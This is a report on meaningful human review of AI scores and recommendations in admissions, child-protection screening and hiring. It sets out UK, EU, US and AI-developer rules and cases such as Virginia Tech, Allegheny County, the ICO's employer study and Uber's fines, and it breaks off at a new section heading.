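# Human review of AI recommendations in admissions, safeguarding and HR: what is required, how to set it up and how to test it

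## How a score becomes a decision about a person

Human review of AI recommendations means that a person checks a software tool's output about someone before an organisation acts on it, or re-examines it afterwards if the person concerned objects. Universities use such tools to score application essays, child-protection services to estimate the risk to a child, and employers to rank job applicants. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, and the developer is the one that makes it. The reviewer is the member of staff who sees the tool's output and confirms or changes it.

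The output takes several forms. A score places one person on a scale. A rank compares that person with the other applicants, so the same CV can come third one week and fortieth the next. A flag is a yes-or-no mark, usually showing that a score has crossed a threshold, the cutoff above or below which the organisation treats a case differently. Some tools write text instead, such as a summary of a recommendation letter or a draft reply. A summary gives the reviewer no number to question, and its omissions are easy to miss.

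### An essay, a phone call and a CV

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Two people scored each of an applicant's four short essays on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. For the next cycle, a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) replaced one of the two readers (Virginia Tech, 2025). A second person now steps in if the human and model scores differ by more than two points. Juan Espinoza, the university's head of enrolment, said in Fortune (2025) that it trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric.

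The model scores each essay and the score goes to the admissions office, whose staff alone decide whom to admit. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model serves only to confirm a human reader's score. An application waits until someone acts on it. When the two scores are within two points of each other, no second person reads the essay, which saves the university labour. At four essays per applicant, the old system needed about 460,000 human readings a year. The new one needs half that number, plus extra readings for essays on which the two scores disagree.

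When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener records the allegation, checks the names against the county's data and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has been in use since 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool uses administrative records, such as earlier referrals to child welfare, to produce a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers built it by looking through nearly 77,000 past referrals for recorded facts associated with later trouble. Their first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but they dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

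The score and the children's ages determine what the screener sees. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows a high-risk label instead of the number, and the software pre-selects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screen shows a low-risk label and the software pre-selects dismissal. In other cases, the software pre-selects nothing. A pre-selected answer stands unless a supervisor overrides it, which means deciding differently from the tool's recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. The investigator who takes on the case never sees the score.

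The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how a typical job application is handled in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Software searches a CV or a set of answers to a chatbot for certain words, skills or qualifications and produces a score or a rank. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An application below the threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has opened it.

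A manager who does look at a tool's output usually sees it on a dashboard. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The greens get decision support, meaning that a person weighs the tool's output with other information before deciding. The reds get a solely automated decision, because there is no meaningful human involvement even though a person clicked the button. In UK law, that difference determines which protections apply. The manager is rubber-stamping the reds, or approving the tool's outputs without considering whether they are right. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without checking it enough to catch errors and omissions.

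### Where a person can enter

A deployer can bring people into this sequence at four points, and most of the processes above use more than one.

People can set the rules in advance. Recruiters choose how much weight a tool gives to adaptability or resourcefulness, and Allegheny's managers chose 18 as the start of the high-risk band. The simplest rules are yes-or-no items that recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. In *Key findings*, the ICO treats such a filter as enforcing a fixed rule without considering the candidate, and so not as making a "decision" in the legal sense. Because people who set rules shape thousands of outcomes without looking at any individual case, the ICO does not accept design work alone as human involvement in the decisions that follow.

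People can also review every case. From here on, meaningful human review means that someone able, informed and authorised to change the outcome examines the case before the decision takes effect. The ICO's example is a recruiter who goes through all the scores and profiles, reads the candidates' answers, has their CVs to hand and then decides on each candidate. This takes a lot of time. The ICO describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts; at five minutes each, one person would need more than 20 working weeks to read them all.

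Reviewing only exceptions is appealing, and Virginia Tech does this when it calls in a second reader. The process depends on escalation routing, which is the set of rules for which cases go to staff, to whom and how fast. It also depends on the handoff, the point at which a case passes from the tool to a person, with any accompanying information. However, a mistake that triggers no rule gets no second look. If the human reader and the model both underrate an unusual essay by four points, their scores agree and no second reader is called in.

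Finally, a person can reconsider the decision after a complaint. UK applicants who receive a solely automated decision can contest it and ask for a human to review it. By then the decision has taken effect, and the remedy helps only people who know about it and use it. In child protection, a family that resents an investigation may complain, but a small child whose case the county dismissed will not.

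### Two ways to be wrong

A tool produces a false positive when it reports something that is absent, and a false negative when it misses something that is present. A positive result counts against a family in child protection, where the tool screens for danger, but it counts in an applicant's favour in hiring and admissions, where the tool screens for suitability.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 applicants could do a job well, and a tool passes on 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It sends forward 1,700 people, of whom 900 are false positives, and turns down 8,300, of whom 200 are false negatives. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false negatives but add false positives. A reviewer who checked the rejected files would find about one wrongly rejected applicant in every 41, which may be partly why busy managers stop checking them.

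In hiring, the main harm from a false positive is an unnecessary interview, which also gives the employer a chance to correct the error. When a false negative leads to a rejection, the applicant loses the job and the employer never finds out about the mistake, because nobody observes how that person would have performed. Admissions works in much the same way, except that places are limited, so an inflated score for one applicant can push out another. At Virginia Tech, the essay score is only one part of the file, so an error in it may not change the result.

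The stakes are much higher in child protection. A false positive subjects a family to an investigation without good cause. A false negative can leave children in danger. CBS News reported a case from before Allegheny County had its tool, in which neighbours repeatedly called the county about a mother of two boys, but caseworkers never checked. One night she left the boys, aged seven and four, at home alone, and both died in a fire. The county's director thought a score might have helped.

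The county wanted the tool to reduce both kinds of error. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that before the tool was introduced, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk referrals for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If the county used the model itself to grade that risk, as seems likely, these figures show that screeners disagreed with the model but are only indirect evidence that the screeners were wrong. Errors are hard to identify in general because a judge's decision to remove a child is a stand-in for harm. A high score followed by no removal may mean a false alarm or a family that got help in time.

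### What the review is for

Organisations and the people they judge expect a reviewer to do other things besides catch errors, such as consider context. The Allegheny score is based on administrative records, whereas screeners also have the caller's account. Researchers who observed and interviewed the screeners found that they used details of the allegation to work out what had probably happened, and then relied on the score or overruled it.

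Another reason to involve a person is that someone should answer for the decision. DreamApply's *Secure and governed use of AI in admissions* (2026) quotes Lauri Elevant, a founder of the admissions software company, as saying that "a human has to take the last step". The sponsored article is about a product that filters and ranks thousands of applications down to a manageable pool. A person who takes the last step can answer for the choices made within that pool, but it is harder to see how they could answer for the applicants the filter removed unless they looked at those as well.

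The remaining purpose is respect. A Virginia Tech student told WSLS (2025), a local television station, that applying is very personal and that having a person read the essay adds an "element of understanding", even if it takes longer. According to survey results in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

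A process can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Virginia Tech's two-point rule may well catch more scoring errors than the old four-point rule did, but fewer people now read each essay. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with the help of an AI model, reports Espinoza's argument that software reads the ten-thousandth essay the same way as the first. Sceptics in the profession reply that human readers bring other things to a file besides fatigue. Consistent scoring can also be inaccurate, since a model that undervalues a certain kind of essay will do so every time. The manager's glance at the red candidates makes someone answerable for each rejection but does very little else.

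### How many organisations use these tools, and how many say they check

Automatic scoring of written applications was still rare in US admissions in mid-2025. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of about 2,800 institutions, of which 345, about one in eight, replied. Fewer than 5% of respondents used AI to review written materials, while 16% were considering automatic scoring. The answers cover the admissions cycle before Virginia Tech's change.

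Counts of predictive tool use in US child welfare differ. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found the tools in use in at least 11 states. In December 2025 StateScoop wrote that only a handful of agencies used them, and of 21 agencies at a federal meeting that month, only those from four states had counties with such tools. The ACLU had searched news reports, public records and tool websites for every state, so the smaller number does not prove that use has declined. Federal policy favours growth. The Administration for Children and Families promoted the models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) and has since offered states $6 million for pilots, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

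Employers are further along in adopting AI. In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, a US association of human resources (HR) professionals, 39% of respondents had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. These figures are rough because SHRM surveyed its own research panel and did not weight the results. More than half of respondents said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

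UK figures depend heavily on what organisations call their own systems. According to the ICO, 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, as did 10% of large ones. The ICO adds that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that truly automated decisions are uncommon because people stay involved. Its own work with employers gives reason to doubt that inference. The *Introduction* to that work explains that the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, most of whom thought it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions covered them, and concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. *Recruitment rewired* makes clear that the ICO chose employers likely to use automated decision-making and that they took part voluntarily, outside any audit. The result is therefore not a national rate, but it does show that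 an employer's own label is weak evidence. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

The most quoted figures on checking come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that surveyed businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Among the 700 businesses using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none. The sample excluded public administration, education, health and social work, and therefore most of the universities, schools and child-protection services that this report covers. About 85% of the businesses were using AI for language tasks such as text generation, where checking can mean proofreading a blog post. One person responsible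 for technology answered for each firm. In follow-up interviews, only a few businesses had a set procedure for checking, and most left it to whoever had used the tool.

Answers like these are fair evidence that managers regard checking as normal, but they do not show how often reviewers override recommendations or how many mistakes reviewers miss. To measure missed mistakes, an organisation would need something like seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong, placed among real or practice cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

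## Telling a tool that supports a decision from one that makes it

Under UK and EU data protection law, whether a tool supports a decision or makes it depends on what a person did in each case before the outcome took effect, not on what the organisation calls the tool. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, an innovation office for London's councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and can also be a legal duty in its own right. A mistake in classification affects the rest of the process. For example, the ICO found employers that lacked the safeguards for automated decisions because they did not think they were making any.

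### Article 22A in the UK

The UK GDPR is the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the main law on how organisations may use personal data. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its article 22 with new articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The old article banned solely automated decisions with serious effects unless the person had consented, a contract made the decision necessary or the law authorised it. Organisations may now make such decisions on almost any legal basis if they tell people and let them object. The ban still applies, with exceptions, to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In most cases, then, an employer may automate a rejection, and whether the tool counts as making the decision or supporting it now determines what the rejected applicant can demand afterwards.

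The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), splits the test into three questions: whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated.

A decision requires some evaluation of the person. A lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, then allows or blocks the lease. A payment system that accepts some cards and refuses others only carries out a choice its owner has already made. The "kill questions" in job applications likewise only carry out a choice the employer has already made.

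Tests with right and wrong answers are harder to classify. An older draft, the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, describes an IT company that marks a multiple-choice aptitude test by computer, ranks the candidates and eliminates the lower-scoring half. The ICO treated this as solely automated decision-making, although the software had only counted correct answers. A company could now argue that it had only set a rule in advance. That argument is weak when the company cuts the bottom half, because each candidate's result depends on how everyone else did. A fixed pass mark of 60% looks much more like a rule. The older draft predates the new law and is under review, so the question is unsettled.

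A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as refusal of a benefit, or a similarly serious effect. The ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on employment and access to education, so rejecting a job applicant or prospective student will normally qualify, but recommending a film will normally not. A decision that would barely affect most people can be significant for a child. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises protecting all of them. Police forces work under a parallel part of the Act that counts only adverse effects.

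Human involvement is the hardest part of the test to apply. Under article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful". It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is automated analysis or prediction of someone's traits, behaviour or performance. Ministers can settle what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case through regulations, which need Parliament's approval.

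The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A manager who could have opened a file but never did would meet this test. Parliament chose different wording for employers, universities and councils, which supports the ICO's view that an unused chance to intervene is not enough.

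### The five criteria

According to the ICO's draft, the person involved should:

1. assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the tool's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
5. take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

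The list is not exhaustive, so meeting all five criteria does not guarantee that the involvement is meaningful. The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody picks get no human involvement. Typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

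The timing of human review can be enough to make a decision solely automated. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Those decisions are solely automated, however well the bank handles the challenges.

In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The case is easy because the manager can check the lateness in a few minutes and may well know the reason for it. A suitability score from a personality test gives a manager much less to check. The ICO acknowledges that complex profiling makes it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome, so the fourth criterion is harder to meet with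 such tools.

The criteria include no minimum reading time or override rate. A trained reviewer with full authority and the whole file could approve every recommendation, and the draft gives no approval rate at which the organisation should be concerned. The ICO's older recruitment draft comes a little closer to setting a threshold, by telling employers to record every override and use the record to evaluate both the tool and the human involvement. It also warns them not to give a recommendation disproportionate weight, but doesn't say how much is disproportionate.

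All this is provisional. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Technology* page gave winter 2026 as the date for the final guidance. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), will presumably issue the final version. Organisations have some reason to follow the draft in the meantime. The ICO regards "meaningful" in article 22A as clarifying what its guidance already required, so a major change seems unlikely.

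### What employers claimed, and what the ICO saw

The ICO's study of recruitment is the most detailed UK evidence of how organisations misclassify their tools. The ICO contacted 37 employers. It found them through web searches and through customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It chose employers to cover a range of sectors, vendors and hiring stages. Sixteen met officials by video and 21 corresponded by email. They supplied risk assessments and privacy notices, and some demonstrated their tools. The ICO reports that most of the tools were used early in hiring, for jobs that attract many applicants or for graduate roles in which candidates have little experience to compare.

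Employers generally made the same argument. They required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates for the next stage by hand, so a person made the decision. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened.

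The example of the manager who reads the green candidates' files and only glances at the red ones comes from this study. Because the tool supports a decision about some candidates and automatically rejects others, an employer cannot classify the tool as a whole, or even its use for a single vacancy. An amber candidate could get either treatment, depending on whether the manager read their answers. The employer has to look at what happened to each candidate. The extra protections apply to the candidates who received the least attention.

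The ICO says employers can either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that some rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. Properly considering every candidate removes much of the labour saving, which the ICO acknowledges is why employers buy these tools. It saw this conflict most clearly when employers rejected candidates. Neither vendors' nor employers' labels reliably show whether a tool is making decisions. In its 2024 audits of developers, the ICO noted that many had not designed or marketed their scoring tools to make decisions, but the later study suggests that employers use them that way.

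*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (ICO, 2026) reports that all 16 employers the ICO judged likely to be making automated decisions (not necessarily the 16 it had met) agreed to act on its recommendations. This is not a legal finding against them. The ICO worked from documents, demonstrations and what employers told it, and did not examine what happened to candidates. The study is good evidence that employers could not back up their claims of human involvement, but it does not show how many of the people they rejected should have gone through.

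### The EU's ban and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU has kept the rule that the UK relaxed. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes that the EU has not loosened its restrictions on automated recruitment, although some member states have authorised automated decisions in certain circumstances.

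*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from basing assessments of human behaviour solely on automated processing. In 2017, guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The EU and UK tests therefore agree that a manager's glance at the red candidates is not enough. A UK employer that misclassifies those rejections has probably left out safeguards, while an EU employer may have had no right to automate them at all.

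EU law also covers a situation that the ICO's criteria do not address directly, in which one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. A bank refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation using it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation, because the bureau that understood the score would not have been the decision-maker and the bank might not have been able to explain it.

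Rijo observes that the ruling brought credit bureaus, as well as lenders, within article 22. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers. It is less clear how strongly a user must draw on the score for article 22 to apply. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The question is harder when a recruiter rejects 70% of the low-ranked candidates after reading their files. On one reading, the vendor's ranking could count as a decision even though the recruiter's review was genuine. The judgment came after the UK had left the EU and does not bind UK courts.

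### The AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies the tool itself, mainly by the purpose its developer intends for it. An annex lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and deciding who gets into a university. Under article 6(3), a tool on the list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must do at least one of these things:

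- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's documents.

Software that checks marks a teacher has already given and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern can fall under the exemption for detecting patterns, according to an example in the Act's introductory text.

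None of the four exemptions applies to a tool that profiles people. If such a tool has a listed use, it is always high-risk, however small its task and however carefully someone reviews its output. The ICO describes suitability scores as a form of profiling, and the EU's definition is much the same. A developer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk label by presenting a ranking of candidates as preparation for the recruiter's decision. However, "high-risk" and "solely automated" are separate labels. If a recruiter reads every file and decides independently, the ranking tool is decision support under the GDPR but still high-risk under the AI Act.

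### California and New York City

California's rules on automated decision-making technology will apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This is close to the ICO's list, but usefully requires the analysis to include more than the output.

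An earlier draft of the California privacy regulator's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, such as a score the reviewer mainly relied on. The regulator dropped that wording before it finalised the rules in July 2025. An employer now appears to fall outside the rules if its recruiter analyses each ranking and each CV, even if the recruiter then nearly always follows the ranking.

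By contrast, the text of New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. But the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 30% of the weight, and the CV and a work sample 35% each. The score assists the decision and might decide most close cases, but the employer can say that the law does not apply.

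*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, looked for the effects of this wording. For the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that the law requires employers to publish, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such a tool, and some may have decided that theirs did not substantially assist anyone. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, which is the problem the title refers to. Nearly all the published audits cleared a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, so employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. The study shows how easily an employer can decide that the law does not cover its tool without anyone being able to check, but it does not establish how many did so.

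### Uber's drivers

The largest penalty so far for solely automated decisions concerns work, although not hiring. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Among other things, the drivers objected to being automatically disconnected from the app. The Dutch authority took on the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority first fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, then €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

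The Dutch DPA fined Uber a further €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, over disconnections between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the DPA found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were deactivated. Uber had also told them too little about the automated decisions. It has since stopped the violations.

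Uber disputes much of this, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to inflate a fare, were usually brief, and that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many people the whole case affected. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final ruling.

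The fine is less useful for designing a review process than its size suggests. According to the CNIL, the decisions involved no human intervention at all, so the Dutch authority did not have to say how much would have been enough.

An earlier case came closer to that question. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers know and what they did in each case.

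Employers can expect more attention of this kind, because European data protection authorities have chosen recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same topic in parallel and compare their findings.

### Classifying three tools

A deployer can get most of the way to a classification with five steps.

1. List every outcome the process can produce, including quiet ones such as a dismissed referral or an application that no one opens.
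2. For each outcome, establish whether the software evaluated the person or applied a fixed rule, and how seriously the result affects them.
3. Pick ordinary cases from the group that gets the least attention. Find out what someone with the authority to change the outcome looked at before it took effect. If the answer is nothing, or only the score, treat those decisions as solely automated.
4. Compare the scores with the final outcomes to see how closely staff follow them, and note who supplies the score.
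5. In the EU, check separately whether the AI Act lists the use and whether the tool profiles people.

The table shows how the tests apply to a CV ranker, an essay scorer like Virginia Tech's and a referral risk score like Allegheny County's. It assumes each tool is used in the place concerned.

| Tool and how staff use it | UK, article 22A | EU, GDPR article 22 | EU, AI Act | California | New York City |
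|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker; the manager glances at low-ranked candidates and rejects them | Solely automated | Solely automated, and unlawful without an exception | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
| CV ranker; the recruiter reads every file but gives the rank the most weight | Probably decision support | Decision support for the employer, but the vendor's ranking may be a decision | High-risk | Not covered | Covered |
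| Essay scorer; admissions staff read the whole file and decide | Decision support | Decision support | High-risk if it profiles applicants; otherwise arguable | Not covered | Not covered (employment only) |
| Referral risk score; staff accept a pre-selected answer | Solely automated if no one with authority examined the case | The same, and the score's supplier may also be making a decision | Not listed by name | Not covered (businesses only) | Not covered (employment only) |

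The rules differ most on the CV ranker when the recruiter is conscientious. Reading every file satisfies California, and probably the ICO, because a capable person has considered the candidate and could have chosen differently. New York City's rules depend on the weight given to the score, so the same recruiter brings the tool within the law by letting the rank count for more than anything else. The reverse can also happen. An employer whose written policy gives the rank the same weight as the CV and a work sample can argue that the tool falls outside New York City's law. But if its managers in fact reject low-ranked candidates at a glance, the ICO would call those rejections solely automated, regardless of the policy.

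The essay scorer is the safest of the three under data protection law, because admissions staff make the decision with the whole file available to them. This holds only if they open the file. If staff sorted applicants by essay score and never reached the bottom of the list, the applicants there would be in the same position as the red candidates. The AI Act is harder to apply. The model resembles the software that checks a teacher's marks, because the university uses it to check a person's score. But it also replaced a second human reader, so it is difficult to argue that it replaces no one's assessment. If scoring what applicants write about themselves counts as profiling, the model is high-risk even if that argument succeeds.

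With the referral score, only a supervisor can override a pre-selected answer, so the screener's lack of authority is the weak point. If a call screener reads the allegation carefully and disagrees but does not ask the supervisor, the pre-selected answer stands. A supervisor who sees only the cases that screeners bring forward has not considered the others. Under the ICO's criteria, the person who considers the case should also have the power to change the result. The middle scores are much easier to defend as decision support, because the software pre-selects nothing for them.

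Decisions to dismiss a safeguarding concern need the same scrutiny as decisions to investigate one. The ICO's draft treats effects on children as a reason to find a decision significant, and dismissing a concern can leave a child in danger, which is a more serious effect than most job applicants face when they are rejected.

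## Finding which rules require human review

A tool that counts only as decision support under data protection law can still need human review under another rule. The duty may come from the contract with the company that supplies the tool's AI model, the EU's AI Act, professional guidance, US state law or the general law on how public bodies make decisions. Several of these can apply at once, and their requirements sometimes differ. For example, since February 2026, UK data protection law has let employers automate most rejections if they provide safeguards, but an employer that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to do this would break its contract with Anthropic.

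### The developers' terms of use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on what customers may do with their models. These rules can also apply to an organisation that uses a model through another company's product. Anthropic, for example, applies its policy to the end users of products that integrate Claude. The rules matter when an organisation uses a language model to read CVs, essays or case notes. They do not apply to the Allegheny score, which comes from a statistical model that researchers built for the county.

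Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is the most specific of the four. It lists 11 areas in which a recommendation about a person counts as high-risk. Employment includes screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates, as well as promotion, pay, shifts and discipline. Education includes admitting, rejecting or ranking applicants, expelling students, and grading exams (other than multiple-choice ones) that determine admission or graduation. Public services include deciding who is eligible for benefits, assistance or essential services.

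In each area, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the organisation implements a decision based on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. That person remains responsible for the result. The organisation must also tell the applicant or claimant clearly that it used AI. Anthropic's requirements are close to the ICO's five criteria, but they do not include a record of what the reviewer did.

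The exclusions allow more use without human review than the main rule suggests. The requirements do not cover internal summaries or analysis that fall short of the final recommendation. They arguably do not apply to a recruiter who has Claude summarise 300 CVs and then ranks the candidates from the summaries alone, even though anything Claude left out cannot affect the ranking. They also exclude applying a fixed rule, much as the ICO excludes "kill questions".

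An organisation may grant a public benefit in full without human review where the law allows it, but hiring and admissions have no such exception. An employer that lets Claude send strong candidates to interview without human review therefore breaks the policy, even though the decision favours those candidates.

The 11 areas do not include child protection, and deciding whether to investigate a family is not clearly a decision about eligibility for a service. Anthropic also bans its customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement, including decisions to investigate. In England, police and social workers often decide together how to respond to suspected abuse, so a tool that recommends an investigation could fall under the ban, even with human review. Anthropic says it may agree different restrictions with some government customers. A council planning such a tool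 would be wise to first get Anthropic's written answer on whether it is allowed.

*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that the new version leaves the high-risk duties unchanged and only makes the list more precise. That may understate the change for employers. Anthropic's 2025 update limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. An HR department that used Claude to rank CVs for its own managers could have argued that no consumer saw the output. The current policy has no such limit and explicitly lists candidate ranking.

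OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in education, employment and essential government services, among other areas. The prohibition covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. This is broad enough to cover admissions and probably child protection, although the policy mentions neither. OpenAI does not specify who should review the action, what authority they need or when the review should happen. A company could try to argue that hearing appeals from rejected applicants counts as human review. The natural reading is that someone reviews the action before it takes effect, but OpenAI's wording, unlike Anthropic's, does not make this explicit.

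OpenAI separately bans evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, and gives profiling as an example. This clause may matter more to anyone who scores people. Taken literally, it would rule out scoring a candidate's resilience from interview answers, even if a recruiter carefully checked the score. But the policy also allows employment decisions subject to human review, so OpenAI probably means something closer to social scoring. A deployer whose tool infers personality should still ask OpenAI whether the ban applies.

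The other two policies are older and less strict. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from automating decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas "without human supervision". Its examples include employment and social welfare but not education. Supervision could mean monitoring a system's overall performance without reviewing individual cases. The rule also covers only harmful decisions, so Google's customers may let a model advance candidates by itself, at least while there are enough places that advancing one person doesn't mean rejecting another.

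Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services (April 2025) requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may have a consequential impact on someone's employment or life opportunities, legal position or human rights, or that may cause physical or psychological harm. University admission is plausibly a life opportunity, and a mistaken decision about a child at risk can cause harm. The code applies to OpenAI models used through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so which rules apply depends on the supplier as well as the model.

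| Developer | Admissions | Employment | Social services | Who reviews, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named | Named | Benefits and essential services named; child protection not | A qualified person with authority to change the output, before the decision |
| OpenAI | "Education" | Named | "Essential government services" | Not specified |
| Google | Not named | Named | "Social welfare" | Not specified; "supervision" only |
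| Microsoft | Covered by "life opportunities" | Named | Covered by risk of harm | Not specified; oversight must be "appropriate" |

### What a developer can enforce

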